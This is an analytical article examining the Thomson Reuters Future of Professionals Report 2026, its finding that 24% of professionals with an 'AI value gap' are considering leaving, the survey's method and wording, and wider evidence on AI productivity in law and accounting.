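# The 2026 Thomson Reuters finding that one in four professionals may quit over their employers' AI failures

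## The survey and how it arrived at one in four

Thomson Reuters sells research databases, software and news to lawyers, accountants and other professionals. Every year it surveys people in those occupations about how technology is changing their work. The fourth edition, the *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, came out on 22 June 2026. It draws on a survey of 1,816 people in 62 countries, conducted in March and April of that year. The respondents work in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, either at private firms that sell advice or in the in-house departments of companies and governments.

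Of the respondents who saw some difference between what AI can do and what their organisation delivers with it, 24% were considering leaving that organisation within two years. HCAMag, a news site for human resources managers, ran the story under the headline *Nearly 1 in 4 professionals may quit over AI failures*.

The 24% is part of a broader argument by Thomson Reuters that organisations get too little out of AI despite heavy use. In the survey, 74% of respondents use AI tools several times a week, and 44% several times a day. Thomson Reuters calls the shortfall the AI value gap, meaning a difference of any size between what AI technology can do and what a respondent's organisation delivers with it. It attributes much of this to an execution gap, the difference between an organisation's stated AI strategy and what its staff do from day to day. Not every organisation has a named AI strategy,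 meaning an AI direction that respondents could identify as their organisation's own. Thomson Reuters recommends change management, the work of getting an organisation's people to adopt a new way of working, as the remedy.

Professional-grade AI means products made for legal, tax or similar work and built on checked professional content. Staff who lack it may turn to shadow AI, meaning tools that their employer has not approved and cannot see.

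According to this argument, dissatisfied staff then begin to think of leaving. A turnover intention is a stated thought, wish or plan to leave an employer. It differs from voluntary turnover, which is the share of staff who resign in a given period. When someone resigns, the replacement cost is what the employer spends or loses because that person leaves and it has to hire and train another. Thomson Reuters puts this at $232,000 per person. The survey could measure only intentions, not resignations, because it asked about the following two years and its results appeared about two months later.

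### Who answered

Three companion papers from Thomson Reuters, one for each of its main customer groups, show how the sample divides. *Actionable insights for law firm leaders* (2026) draws on 736 people in law firms in 46 countries. *Actionable insights for tax & audit firm leaders* (2026) draws on 538 people in more than 40 countries. *Actionable insights for corporate leaders* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, with 203 people in corporate legal departments, 151 in tax, accounting and global trade roles and 50 in risk and compliance, for a total of 404. The three papers together leave 138 of the 1,816 respondents unaccounted for, who presumably work in government departments.

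The papers also give separate figures for leaving, though not the same ones for each group. The last two columns of the table are percentages of those who report an AI value gap.

| Where respondents work | Respondents | Share of sample | Considering leaving within two years | Considering leaving within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 736 | 41% | not given | 12% |
| Tax and audit firms | 538 | 30% | 29% | not given |
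| Corporate departments | 404 | 22% | 30% | not given |
| Remainder, presumably government | 138 | 8% | not given | not given |
| All respondents | 1,816 | 100% | 24% | 13% |

The law firm paper gives only the 12-month figure, which is close to the average, but the two-year figure can be roughly estimated. Corporate departments and tax and audit firms are both well above the overall 24%, so the rest of the sample must be below it. If the value gap is equally common in every group and Thomson Reuters did not weight the answers, the two-year figure for law firms and the remaining respondents together is about 18%. By this estimate, lawyers in private practice, the largest group in the survey, are much less inclined to leave than the headline suggests.

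### From 24% to about 397 people

The 24% is a share of only those respondents who reported some degree of AI value gap. About 91% of the 1,816 people surveyed, or about 1,653, reported one. Of these, 24% is about 397 people, or just under 22% of everyone surveyed. Both published percentages are rounded, so the true count could be anywhere from about 386 to 407.

By the same calculation, the 13% who are considering leaving within 12 months are about 215 people, or 12% of all respondents. If those 215 are among the 397, as seems likely, just over half of the people considering leaving are thinking of doing so within a year.

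The 24% covers only respondents who reported a value gap, but they make up 91% of the sample, so the share of all respondents is similar, at 22%. The other 9%, about 163 people, reported no gap. Some of them may also be considering leaving, over pay, a bad manager or a long commute, but Thomson Reuters gives no figure for them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether people who see a gap are any more likely to consider leaving than people who see none, which is the comparison that would connect the 24% to AI.

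The report finds the greatest risk among mid-career professionals, whom Thomson Reuters describes as the heaviest users of AI and the most mobile. Almost three in ten of them would move to another employer within two years if AI falls short of their expectations, about five points above the average. Over the next 12 months, 14% are thinking of doing so, against an average of 13%, but that difference is too small to support a conclusion. The report also describes as "most mobile" the respondents who want AI to bring about a complete rebuilding of their organisation's services. One in five of them is considering a move within two years. That is lower than the 24%, and slightly lower than the 22% of all respondents, so either the questions or the bases must differ in a way the report does not explain.

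### How the wording hardened

Thomson Reuters most often describes the result as professionals "considering leaving", which is the mildest of its descriptions. Someone who looked through job advertisements after a bad week could truthfully say they were considering leaving. Elsewhere in the same report, however, one in four of those with a gap "expects to leave" within two years, which is a prediction about their own conduct.

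Thomson Reuters' press release of 22 June, *AI is Ready but Firms are Not* (2026), states the finding in several ways. A line at the top describes companies as "at risk of losing 24% of talent within two years". This presents what some staff are considering as a loss to the employer, and it applies the figure to the whole workforce instead of only to people who report a gap. Further down, the heading "Talent is leaving" is followed directly by the correct finding, with the right base and the word "considering".

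The wording is stronger still on the company's blog. Thomson Reuters' *What the Future of Professionals Report reveals about a profession under pressure* says one in four of those with a gap is "already planning to leave", which usually implies a decision and perhaps a date. The HCAMag story opens with similarly strong wording, describing the same people as "prepared to resign", but later uses the milder phrase "weighing an exit".

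Other outlets varied in how much of the press release's wording they adopted. O'Bannon's *How Falling Behind on AI Implementation Could Cost Firms Clients and Talent* (2026), an article for accountants, used the release's line about losing 24% of talent as its summary. Legal Tech Monitor's *Lackluster AI Performance Tests Talent Retention Client Satisfaction* (2026) changed the motive, saying that professionals were considering leaving "out of disillusionment with AI". That is nearly the opposite of the survey's complaint, since the AI value gap presumes that the technology can do more than the employer gets from it. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi's LawNext article, *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), kept to the finding. It identifies the group the percentage refers to before giving the percentage, and says only that its members are "considering"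 leaving. Anyone who read past the top of the release could have found the accurate version, and most of the stronger wording had already appeared in Thomson Reuters' own texts.

Less visibly, the versions also differ on whether respondents are considering leaving now, without conditions, or would leave only if nothing improves. Runyon (2026), in *2026 Future of Professionals*, an article for the company's research arm, added "if things don't change", and Thomson Reuters added "if the gap is not addressed" on its Australian website. The company's paper for tax and audit firms combines the two, reporting that 29% are "already considering leaving", or intend to go within two years, if the gap persists. Wirth (2026), in *What the "2026 Future of Professionals Report" says tax & audit firm*, then wrote that almost one in three would consider leaving if their expectations of AI "are not met within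 the next two years", which applies the deadline to the employer's progress with AI and leaves the departure without a date.

These questions would probably draw different answers. A person who is content today can easily agree that two more years of poor tools might make them think about moving. That answer is much weaker evidence of resignations next year than a statement that they are already looking. The exact wording of the question would show which version is right.

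Thomson Reuters also does not always state the base for its percentages. Its European website gave the 24% as a share of all professionals, and its page introducing the corporate paper did the same with the 30%. The gap has more than one definition too. The press release defines it as the difference between what the technology can do and what the organisation delivers. *The AI execution gap*, a Thomson Reuters article for law firm leaders, defines it as the difference between what AI promises and what it delivers for respondents "personally". A lawyer whose firm profits greatly from AI but who still works until nine at night would have a gap by the second definition and perhaps none by the first.

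### What the company discloses about its method

The web report describes its method in two sentences, which give the number of respondents, their professions, the months of the survey, the number of countries and the kinds of employer. The companion papers add the breakdown by sector, and the one for tax and audit firms also states that more than half of the corporate respondents represent organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more.

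None of these pages includes an explanation of how Thomson Reuters found its respondents, who may have come from its customer lists, a commercial panel of people who take surveys for a reward, or open invitations. The pages also do not include the questions, the response rate, or any information on whether the company weighted the answers (counted some respondents more than others to make the sample resemble the professions at large). They do not define "mid-career" by age, rank or years of experience, or give the number of mid-career respondents. They also give no breakdown by country, and the 62 countries average only 29 respondents each.

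The missing questions make some of the results hard to reconcile. The report gives the share of professionals whose organisation's approach to AI does not match their own preference as 35% in one place and nearly half in another. Both figures may be correct if they come from different questions or different groups of respondents. At least one discrepancy is plainly an error. Thomson Reuters wrote on its Australian website that only 35% see their organisation's AI strategy affecting their daily work, but in the survey 35% is the share who do *not* see it.

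The pages also give no margin of error, but it is easy to calculate. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.24 and *n* at 1,653, the margin is 0.021, or about 2 percentage points. If the sample were random, the true figure would probably lie between 22% and 26%. Smaller groups have wider margins, at about 4 points for tax and audit firms, 5 for corporate departments, and up to 14 for a percentage based on the 50 people in risk and compliance.

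The formula measures only how far chance in selecting the sample could move a result from the true figure. It assumes that the sample was random, with every professional in the population having a known chance of selection, and that the people who answered do not differ from those who ignored the invitation. The published method supports neither assumption.

If professionals who are thinking of leaving were twice as likely as their colleagues to fill in a survey about AI at work, a result of 24% would correspond to a true share of about 14%. If they were half as likely, the true share would be about 39%. These ratios are invented, and there is no particular reason to believe either result, but they show that a fairly modest difference in who replies can move the result by 10 or 15 points, far more than the 2-point margin of error. A larger sample would reduce the error from chance but not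 the error from recruitment.

### The publisher's interest, and what speaks for the survey

Thomson Reuters sells a solution to the problem its survey describes. Its main AI product is CoCounsel, an assistant for legal, tax, audit and compliance work. On 24 February 2026, four months before the report, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that CoCounsel had reached one million users. In the announcement, the chief executive, Steve Hasker, described the product as built for moments when "being almost right is not good enough". He repeats the argument almost word for word in his foreword to the June report, where he also names CoCounsel and says that general-purpose AI tools are not sufficient for this kind of work.

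The report judges AI tools by Thomson Reuters' own standard, "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a trademark the company uses to market its products. The company defines such AI as resting on authoritative specialist content, strict privacy and security, subject-matter expertise, outputs that users can verify, and live human support. The survey found that professionals want AI to protect confidential data (96%), to base its output on authoritative content (94%) and to give reasoning that they can explain and defend (90%). These answers are what one would expect from lawyers and auditors, but the report presents them as the minimum conditions for Fiduciary-Grade AI, which ties a demand nearly everyone shares to the company's brand. LawNext remarked on how closely the findings match the company's positioning of its legal products.

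Thomson Reuters' branding appears in some of the results. According to the press release, nearly one in three of those who already use "professional-grade" AI tools would turn down a job that did not offer them. The report calls the tools in the same finding "fiduciary-grade". Each of the three companion papers opens with a foreword by the president of the division that sells to its readers. The paper for tax and audit firms advises them to approve a professional-grade tool built on verified content, then says that Fiduciary-Grade AI is designed to meet those conditions. An employer who believes that a quarter of the staff may quit over poor AI has a strong reason to take that advice.

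Thomson Reuters can have an interest in the 24% figure and still have counted it honestly. That interest is more likely to have affected which questions the company asked, which results it put first, and which verbs its press office chose. The evidence is clearest in the choice of verbs.

Parts of the report also don't fit a sales pitch. It attributes the problem mainly to bad management rather than missing software, and the head of the division wrote in the corporate paper that "no software license alone will solve" it. Thomson Reuters also reported that 18% of professionals with access to professional-grade AI are not using it. The report's conclusion is less alarming than the press release, stating that no single finding "describes a crisis".

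One of the survey's strengths is its size, since few surveys of AI at work reach 1,816 people in fields as narrow as tax, audit and global trade. It also covers both firms and in-house departments, which allows comparisons between sellers and buyers of professional advice. Comparisons between groups within the survey may also be more reliable than the overall percentages, because a recruitment flaw that affected every group alike would partly cancel out.

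The survey has run every year since 2023, when it covered about 1,200 legal and tax professionals, as Feldman reported at the time in *Transformational*. The second edition had 2,200 respondents in more than 50 countries, according to Future of Work Hub's *Future of Professionals Report 2024* (2024). The 2025 edition had 2,275 respondents, who answered online, according to a note on method that Legal Support Network reproduced. The 2026 web report does not state whether respondents answered online. An annual survey could in principle show whether more professionals are thinking of leaving than before, but the 2026 report gives no earlier figure to compare with its 24%.

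## How much value organisations get from AI

74% of respondents use AI several times a week and 91% see a value gap, but these figures don't show how much value they get from AI or how large the gap is. The usage figures measure how often people use AI tools, but not for how long or for what purpose, so the 74% would include a tax adviser who asks a chatbot to shorten three emails a week.

Surveys that ask how many hours people use AI find fairly light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions and averaged around 1.8 hours. Lawyers and accountants may well use it more, but even daily use can add up to only a few hours a week.

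Another Thomson Reuters survey suggests that adoption is less complete. In the *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,500 professionals, 40% said their organisations use generative AI, up from 22% a year before. That question was about organisations and only generative AI, while the 74% covers individuals and any kind of AI. Some of the difference may also come from staff who use tools on their own initiative.

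### How 91% can see a gap

The 91% figure has an even lower threshold. *Future of Professionals 2026*, an article for the company's research arm, reports that 91% have felt the gap "to some degree" (Wirth, 2026). That counts a lawyer whose firm has banned AI altogether the same as one who has excellent tools but would like better templates.

By that standard, it is surprising that 9% see no gap, because hardly any organisation uses everything a new technology can do. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, made this point about companies in general in July 2026. The Chinese journalist 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported him as saying that even if AI models stopped improving, users would still be drawing on only a small part of what the models can do. The gap can also widen while an employer gets better at using AI, if the technology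 improves faster.

Many of the 91% who reported a gap must also have said that AI is meeting or exceeding expectations. In the same survey, 66% of respondents whose organisation has a named AI strategy say this about AI's value at work. About 82% of respondents are in that group, since Wirth gives the share with no strategic direction as 18%. Even if the other 9%, who reported no gap, were all in the group, they would make up only 11% of it. So at least 55% of the group gave both answers.

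The answers are consistent because one question compares what the organisation delivers with what the technology can do, and the other compares it with what people expected. For example, an accountant might expect AI to save one hour a week, find that it saves two, and believe that it could save six at a well-equipped firm. AI would then have exceeded the accountant's expectations while saving four hours less than the accountant thinks possible.

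The 91% figure therefore does not show how much value organisations get from AI. Experiments that time people at work and surveys of whole firms provide better evidence, but their results differ greatly.

### Gains on single tasks

In law, most of the controlled evidence comes from students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They timed the students and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

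A follow-up with newer tools found gains in quality too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students who had no AI with students who used either o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, or Vincent AI, a legal assistant that bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. The trial had 127 participants and six assignments, and both tools substantially improved the work in four of the six, according to LawNext (2025). Productivity rose in five of the six, with statistically significant gains of between 50% and 130%. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the research. The makers of the tools gave free access but no money.

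Schwarcz also took part in a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. Using AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The four professors who ran the trial tested whether AI erodes legal reasoning, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They found that using AI early in a task did not weaken students' later understanding of the underlying law.

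The gains were smaller in a trial of narrower work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for a Los Angeles court that has to review up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year. The court usually hears from only one side in these cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The assistant recommends an answer on each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the case file. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed the average requirement 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurately with the assistant than without it. They saved the most time, up to 34%, on requirements that call for a long search through documents.

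The type of AI help also matters. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Students finished 30% sooner, with no measured loss of quality, when AI highlighted the important passages, but AI summaries made them neither faster nor better.

For accounting, the best-known evidence comes from Choi and Xie, of Stanford and MIT (a different Choi from the one who ran the legal trials). They asked 277 accountants to describe three consecutive working weeks in detail, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize companies. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants who used generative AI reported 21% more billable hours and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner than those who did not. MIT Sloan reported that they also moved about 8.5% of their time, or roughly 3.5 hours a week, from routine data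 entry to work such as business communication and quality assurance.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because people chose whether to use AI. Busy accountants, or accountants at well-run firms, may be quicker to adopt it. One of the most quoted results is that AI users supported 55% more clients a week, but CFO Brew (2025) noted that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. The users may have dealt with the same clients more often.

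A large productivity gain on one task can still save little time over a working week. If productivity means output per hour, a 50% gain turns a three-hour task into a two-hour one. To save five hours in a 40-hour week, a lawyer would have to spend 15 hours on tasks where AI helps that much. At the 25.9% time saving in the court trial, it would take about 19 hours, nearly half the week. At the 130% gain, the top of the range, it would take about nine hours.

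The trials may also overstate how much AI helps in practice, because the participants were students rather than experienced lawyers and did isolated assignments with no client, deadline or supervising partner. But they may understate what AI can do now, since o1-preview and the version of Vincent AI in the trial both date from 2024 and today's models are far more capable.

### Returns for whole firms

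Most executives say AI has not yet had a measurable effect. Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and 89% of firms reported no effect. That figure includes the 31% of firms that do not use AI. If all of those reported no effect, as one would expect, then about 84% of the firms that use AI also reported none.

The average gain across all firms was 0.29% over three years. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers counted any effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. Among the few firms that reported any effect, the average was about 2.6%. British firms in the professional and scientific sector, which includes law and accounting, had a higher average gain than firms overall, at 0.5%.

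This survey has a stronger method than Thomson Reuters'. Central banks helped run the panels in three of the four countries, and the American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and confirm who they are. The panels' past answers on sales and employment also closely match official statistics. But executives may not know what AI does for staff several levels below them, and an effect of half a percent is hard for anyone to notice.

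Finance chiefs gave a slightly more favourable account. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 of them in the United States in late 2025. The researchers subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue that each executive attributed to AI, which gave a productivity gain of about 0.6% for 2025 and an expected gain of 1.8% for 2026. Gains were larger at firms that used AI to improve their products or reach more customers. Cutting labour costs was not reliably linked to higher productivity, which suggests that saving staff time is not enough by itself.

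The largest survey on profit comes from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that also advises companies on AI. It polled 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, according to TechSpot. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low*, published in January 2026, reported that AI had both lowered costs and raised revenue for 12% of the chief executives. About a third had seen one or the other, and 56% had seen no significant financial benefit, according to ITPro, while costs had risen for 22%.

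Law firms' finances look much healthier, but AI may have little to do with it. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that the largest US firms reported 13% revenue growth in 2025 while their billable hours hardly grew, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher hourly rates. The researchers, who work for a company that tests legal AI, also found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using AI more thoroughly. If AI were the main source of the big firms' growth, one would expect firms with higher revenue per lawyer to report the more thorough use.

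Evidence on the whole US economy is similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, concluded that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. In November, Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices included. These figures reflect spending on building AI and spending by shareholders who feel richer, and they exclude any productivity gain from using AI. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

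### How saved time goes missing

Individual workers can save a good deal of time with AI while their firms record almost no gain. Part of the difference comes from light use, and the rest from how the saved time is used.

Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 47% of professionals say the individual professional is ultimately responsible for errors in AI-assisted work, so they have good reason to read everything before sending it out. CFO Dive reported that in Choi and Xie's research, 62% of accountants were concerned about errors, and that less experienced accountants gained less because they sometimes trusted the AI when its confidence was low or ignored its useful suggestions. Checking takes less effort when the tool shows its evidence, which is why Worledge and colleagues had their tool highlight the relevant lines in the file.

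Delays elsewhere in the process can further reduce the benefit of AI. If AI cuts the first draft of a contract from four hours to one, but the draft then waits three days for a partner and a week for the other side's lawyers, the client still waits ten days and gets the contract only three hours sooner. Faster drafting can even lengthen the queue, since the partner has more drafts to review but no extra time. The accountants who closed their books 7.5 days sooner show that a whole process can speed up, though bookkeeping involves fewer outsiders than a negotiation.

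Clients can also keep AI away from the work where it would be most valuable. In a model by Zhang and colleagues, a client allows AI on a legal matter if the expected benefit, *b*, is at least as large as the loss the client fears, which is a fraction *ρ* of the matter's value, *v*. The client therefore allows AI only on matters worth at most *b*/*ρ*. If the expected benefit is $5,000 and the client fears losing 0.1% of the matter's value, the limit is $5 million. On larger matters, the law firm works without AI even if it has paid for the software.

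Under hourly billing, a firm that finishes work sooner sends a smaller bill, so the saving goes to the client. Lawyers may also have personal reasons to avoid working faster, because many firms judge them by the hours they record. Thomson Reuters warns that a law firm will struggle to move its lawyers to more valuable work if it still rewards hours spent on routine tasks.

Someone has to decide how to use the free time that is left. Otherwise, staff tend to spend it on email, meetings or extra drafts of the same document, or to work slightly more slowly. They have little incentive to say they have time to spare. In a PwC survey of Austrian employees, only 9% felt valued and rewarded for using AI, according to APA-OTS's *29 % der Österreicher:innen erwarten deutliche Veränderungen ihrer beruflichen Rolle durch KI* (2026).

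In an example with invented numbers, a lawyer uses AI to save five hours a week on research and drafting. Checking the AI's work takes 1.5 hours, which leaves 3.5. One of those hours is no use for other work because it comes in ten-minute gaps or while the lawyer is waiting for a partner's comments. Another 1.5 hours go on email and leaving work earlier. The last hour goes to new paid work, which the firm bills at $300 an hour.

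If the firm bills by the hour, each week it charges for 3.5 fewer hours of old work and one extra hour of new work. It loses $1,050 and gains $300, which leaves it $750 worse off a week, or $34,500 over a year of 46 working weeks. If it charges fixed fees, its income from the old work stays the same and it gains $300 a week, or $13,800 a year, before paying for the software.

| Hours that go to new paid work | Weekly revenue, hourly billing | Weekly revenue, fixed fees |
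|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,050 | no change |
| 1 | −$750 | +$300 |
| 3.5 | no change | +$1,050 |

Under hourly billing, even a firm that fills every saved hour with new work earns only what it did before. To earn more, it has to raise its rates. If a lawyer who used to bill 35 hours a week at $300 an hour now bills 32.5, the firm would need to charge about $323 an hour to make up the loss.

Some of the value in this example goes to the client, who pays $1,050 less each week, and some goes to the lawyer, who gets home earlier, which matters to an employee deciding whether to stay. None of this appears in the firm's revenue. In-house departments do not bill by the hour, but they have a similar problem, since saved time improves their budget only if they send less work to outside firms or put off hiring.

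### The $32 billion estimate

A year before it reported the value gap, Thomson Reuters estimated in the 2025 edition of its survey that AI could save time worth $32 billion a year in the United States. The legal industry accounted for $20 billion of this and certified public accountants for $12 billion. The company announced the figure in a press release, *The AI Adoption Reality Check* (2025), and called it a "wake-up call".

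The estimate is based on predictions from February and March 2025, when respondents expected AI to save professionals an average of five hours a week within the next year. The average prediction a year earlier was four hours. Thomson Reuters valued the five hours at $19,000 per person per year, or about $83 an hour over 46 working weeks. If it used the same value for the US total, the $32 billion covers about 1.7 million people.

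Nobody measured the five hours, and the figure looks high compared with other evidence. Choi and Xie's accountants, who had chosen to use AI, shifted about 3.5 hours a week. The American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for about 1.8 hours a week, so to save five hours they would have to save almost three hours for every hour of use. That is possible for some tasks but unlikely as an average.

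The calculation also assigns a monetary value to every predicted hour, as though none went on checking, waiting or idle time. At Thomson Reuters' valuation, the lawyer in the example saves $19,000 worth of time a year, but the one hour a week that goes to new paid work is worth $3,800. The $32 billion is better understood as an upper limit, reached only if everyone saves the predicted time and puts all of it to good use.

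The year covered by the prediction ended in early 2026, at about the time of the next survey. In his foreword to the report on that survey, Hasker wrote that the improvements organisations had expected in quality, speed and efficiency "have not yet materialized". The 2025 edition had been more positive, with 53% of professionals saying their organisations were already seeing some return on their AI investment.

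### Gains that come late or go unmeasured

Many economists would expect weak results at this stage. New technologies often follow what they call a J-curve, in which productivity stalls or falls while firms pay for training and reorganisation, then rises once the new methods work. In 冯's report, Furman sorts companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have not yet adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and are seeing large gains, and he expects the others to follow.

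The survey of finance chiefs offers some support for this. When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker, the executives reported larger gains than their revenue and employment figures implied. The gains they reported for 2025 were close to those implied by their revenue forecasts for 2026, as would be expected if revenue rose about a year after productivity did. However, the same executives may have been too optimistic in both their reports and their forecasts.

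A bolder version of the argument is that the rise has already begun. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (February 2026), Ma reported one Stanford expert's view that the US economy had entered a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues instead think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors older than generative AI, though they consider large and lasting effects likely in the future. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from more efficient use of labour and equipment, and that it slowed in 2026.

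The later gains in the J-curve come only to firms that invest in new ways of working. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026), published in September, reported that workers' access to training was falling as their use of AI rose.

Other gains may already exist but go unmeasured. Only 18% of professionals in Thomson Reuters' other 2026 survey said their organisation tracks its return on AI, and 40% did not know whether it does. Better quality is especially hard to see in financial results. In the Austrian survey, 57% of employees said AI had improved the quality of their work, while the time savings were limited. In Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues checked 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector, and found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should have refused to do so. An assistant that caught those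 errors would greatly help the people being sued, but it would not increase sales per employee.

So the surveys of executives probably understate what AI has achieved, and the gains may well grow. But the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three years. By comparison, cutting five hours from a 40-hour week with no loss of output would raise productivity by about 14%.

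## Why AI strategies fail to reach daily work

Thomson Reuters blames organisations for the weak results. It wrote in its press release that the technology is ready and "the gap is in execution". Two survey results support this diagnosis. Among respondents whose organisation has a named AI strategy, 35% say daily practice does not match it, and 17% of all respondents say their organisation has no strategic direction on AI.

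The 35% whose organisation's AI strategy does not match their work are a share of the 83% whose organisation has a strategy, so they make up 29% of all respondents. Adding the 17% whose organisation has no strategy gives 46% of all respondents, or about 836 people.

In one of Thomson Reuters' own articles, Runyon wrote that among professionals whose organisation has a formal AI strategy, 35% do not see it in their work and another 17% have no strategic direction at all, for a total of more than half. That cannot be right, because people without a strategy cannot be counted among those with one. Wirth described the total correctly, as roughly half of professionals working where a strategy "either doesn't exist or doesn't match" the reality, but gave the two parts as "almost one-third" and 18%.

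The mismatch is more common in corporate departments, where 44% of respondents with a stated strategy report it, according to Thomson Reuters. In law firms, 50% of respondents say the strategy is invisible in their daily work, but that figure probably includes the 20% whose firms, according to the same paper, have no strategy. Without them, 30% of all law firm respondents have a strategy they don't see in their daily work. That is about 38% of those whose firms have one, which is close to the average. Tax and audit firms seem to have the clearest direction. Thomson Reuters found that only one in ten respondents there is unsure of the firm's ambition for AI or believes it has none, compared with one in four in law firms.

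### Four reasons for the mismatch

Thomson Reuters published the four most common explanations for the mismatch. The report specifies that the percentages for two of them are based only on people who see a mismatch, and the other two presumably are as well. That group is about 528 people, so each explanation's share of everyone surveyed is much smaller.

| Reason | Share of those who see a mismatch | Approximate number of people | Share of all respondents |
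|---|---|---|---|
| Tools are not in place | 47% | 248 | 14% |
| People lack training in the intended way of working | 43% | 227 | 12% |
| The strategy does not set clear operational priorities | 32% | 169 | 9% |
| There is no shared understanding of the strategy | 30% | 158 | 9% |

The shares add up to 152%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one reason. With 528 people, each share would have a margin of error of about 4 points even if the sample were random. A lack of tools may therefore not be more common than a lack of training.

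In one hypothetical case, a law firm announces that AI will write the first draft of every lease but has bought licences for only one office, so most of its lawyers lack the tools to follow the strategy. The tool also cannot open the firm's document store, so associates who have it must download old leases and upload them again one at a time.

Poor training is easier to miss, because a firm can run plenty of courses and still leave staff unprepared. Suppose an audit firm gives staff an hour's demonstration of AI summarising contracts, but nobody explains which figures to check against the original. Careful auditors may then check everything and save no time, while hurried ones check nothing. Thomson Reuters described the missing lesson on its blog as when to trust, double-check or override AI's output.

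Priorities are unclear when a tax partner tells everyone to use AI "wherever possible" two weeks before the filing deadline. Staff cannot tell whether to use it for reading receipts, researching the law or writing to clients, and their targets stay the same. A firm lacks a shared understanding when its litigators believe the rules forbid putting client documents into an AI tool, while its property lawyers do so every day and believe the rules allow it.

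### Whether the barriers are technical

Thomson Reuters concludes that these barriers are "not primarily technical" and that all four are change management problems. The first claim is reasonable, because even if every complaint about tools were technical, those complaints would account for only 47 of the 152 percentage points, or 31% of the reasons given. A survey by Litera, which sells software to law firms, also supports the first claim. In *85% of law firms say clients drive AI investment*, 36% of firms named adoption, training and culture as the biggest gap in their AI strategy.

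The second part goes too far, because "tools are not in place" could mean that no good enough tool exists, that the firm has not paid for one, or that the firm has bought one that does not work with its files. Only the failure to pay for a tool is plainly a management problem. The company's own corporate paper lists a lack of integration between data and tools among the problems. A better communications plan would do little to fix that, and the work takes engineers as well as managers.

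Respondents may also have had few technical answers to choose from. Thomson Reuters has not published the full list of options, so readers cannot tell whether it included "the AI makes too many mistakes" or "it is too slow for my work".

### The comparison between 66% and 22%

The strongest-looking evidence for the diagnosis is that 66% of people whose organisation has a named AI strategy find that AI delivers at least as much value as they expected, against 22% of people whose organisation has none. Thomson Reuters concluded that "simply having an AI strategy produces materially better outcomes". It found a smaller difference among law firms, at 64% against 29%.

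The 44-point difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. If the group without a strategy is the 17%, it has about 309 people, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points around the 22%. People who report a strategy are more satisfied with AI, but this comparison does not show that the strategy is the reason.

Thomson Reuters' conclusion also conflicts with its own diagnosis. If strategies often fail to reach daily work, simply having one should not help much. A better test would separate the 65% of people with a named strategy whose daily practice matches it from the 35% whose practice does not. If a strategy helps only when it reaches daily work, the 35% should be about as dissatisfied as people with no strategy. About 90% of those whose practice matches would then have to be satisfied for the figure among everyone with a strategy to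 be 66%. That is possible but very high, so people whose strategy does not reach their daily work are probably still more satisfied than people without one. Something else about their employers may be helping.

Firm size is one possible explanation. Large firms have committees and technology staff to write an AI strategy, while a practice of three accountants may never need a written one. Large firms also seem to get more from AI. In the *Survey of Law Firm Attorneys*, 31% of respondents at firms with 1,000 or more attorneys reported that AI had increased profitability, compared with 14% of all respondents.

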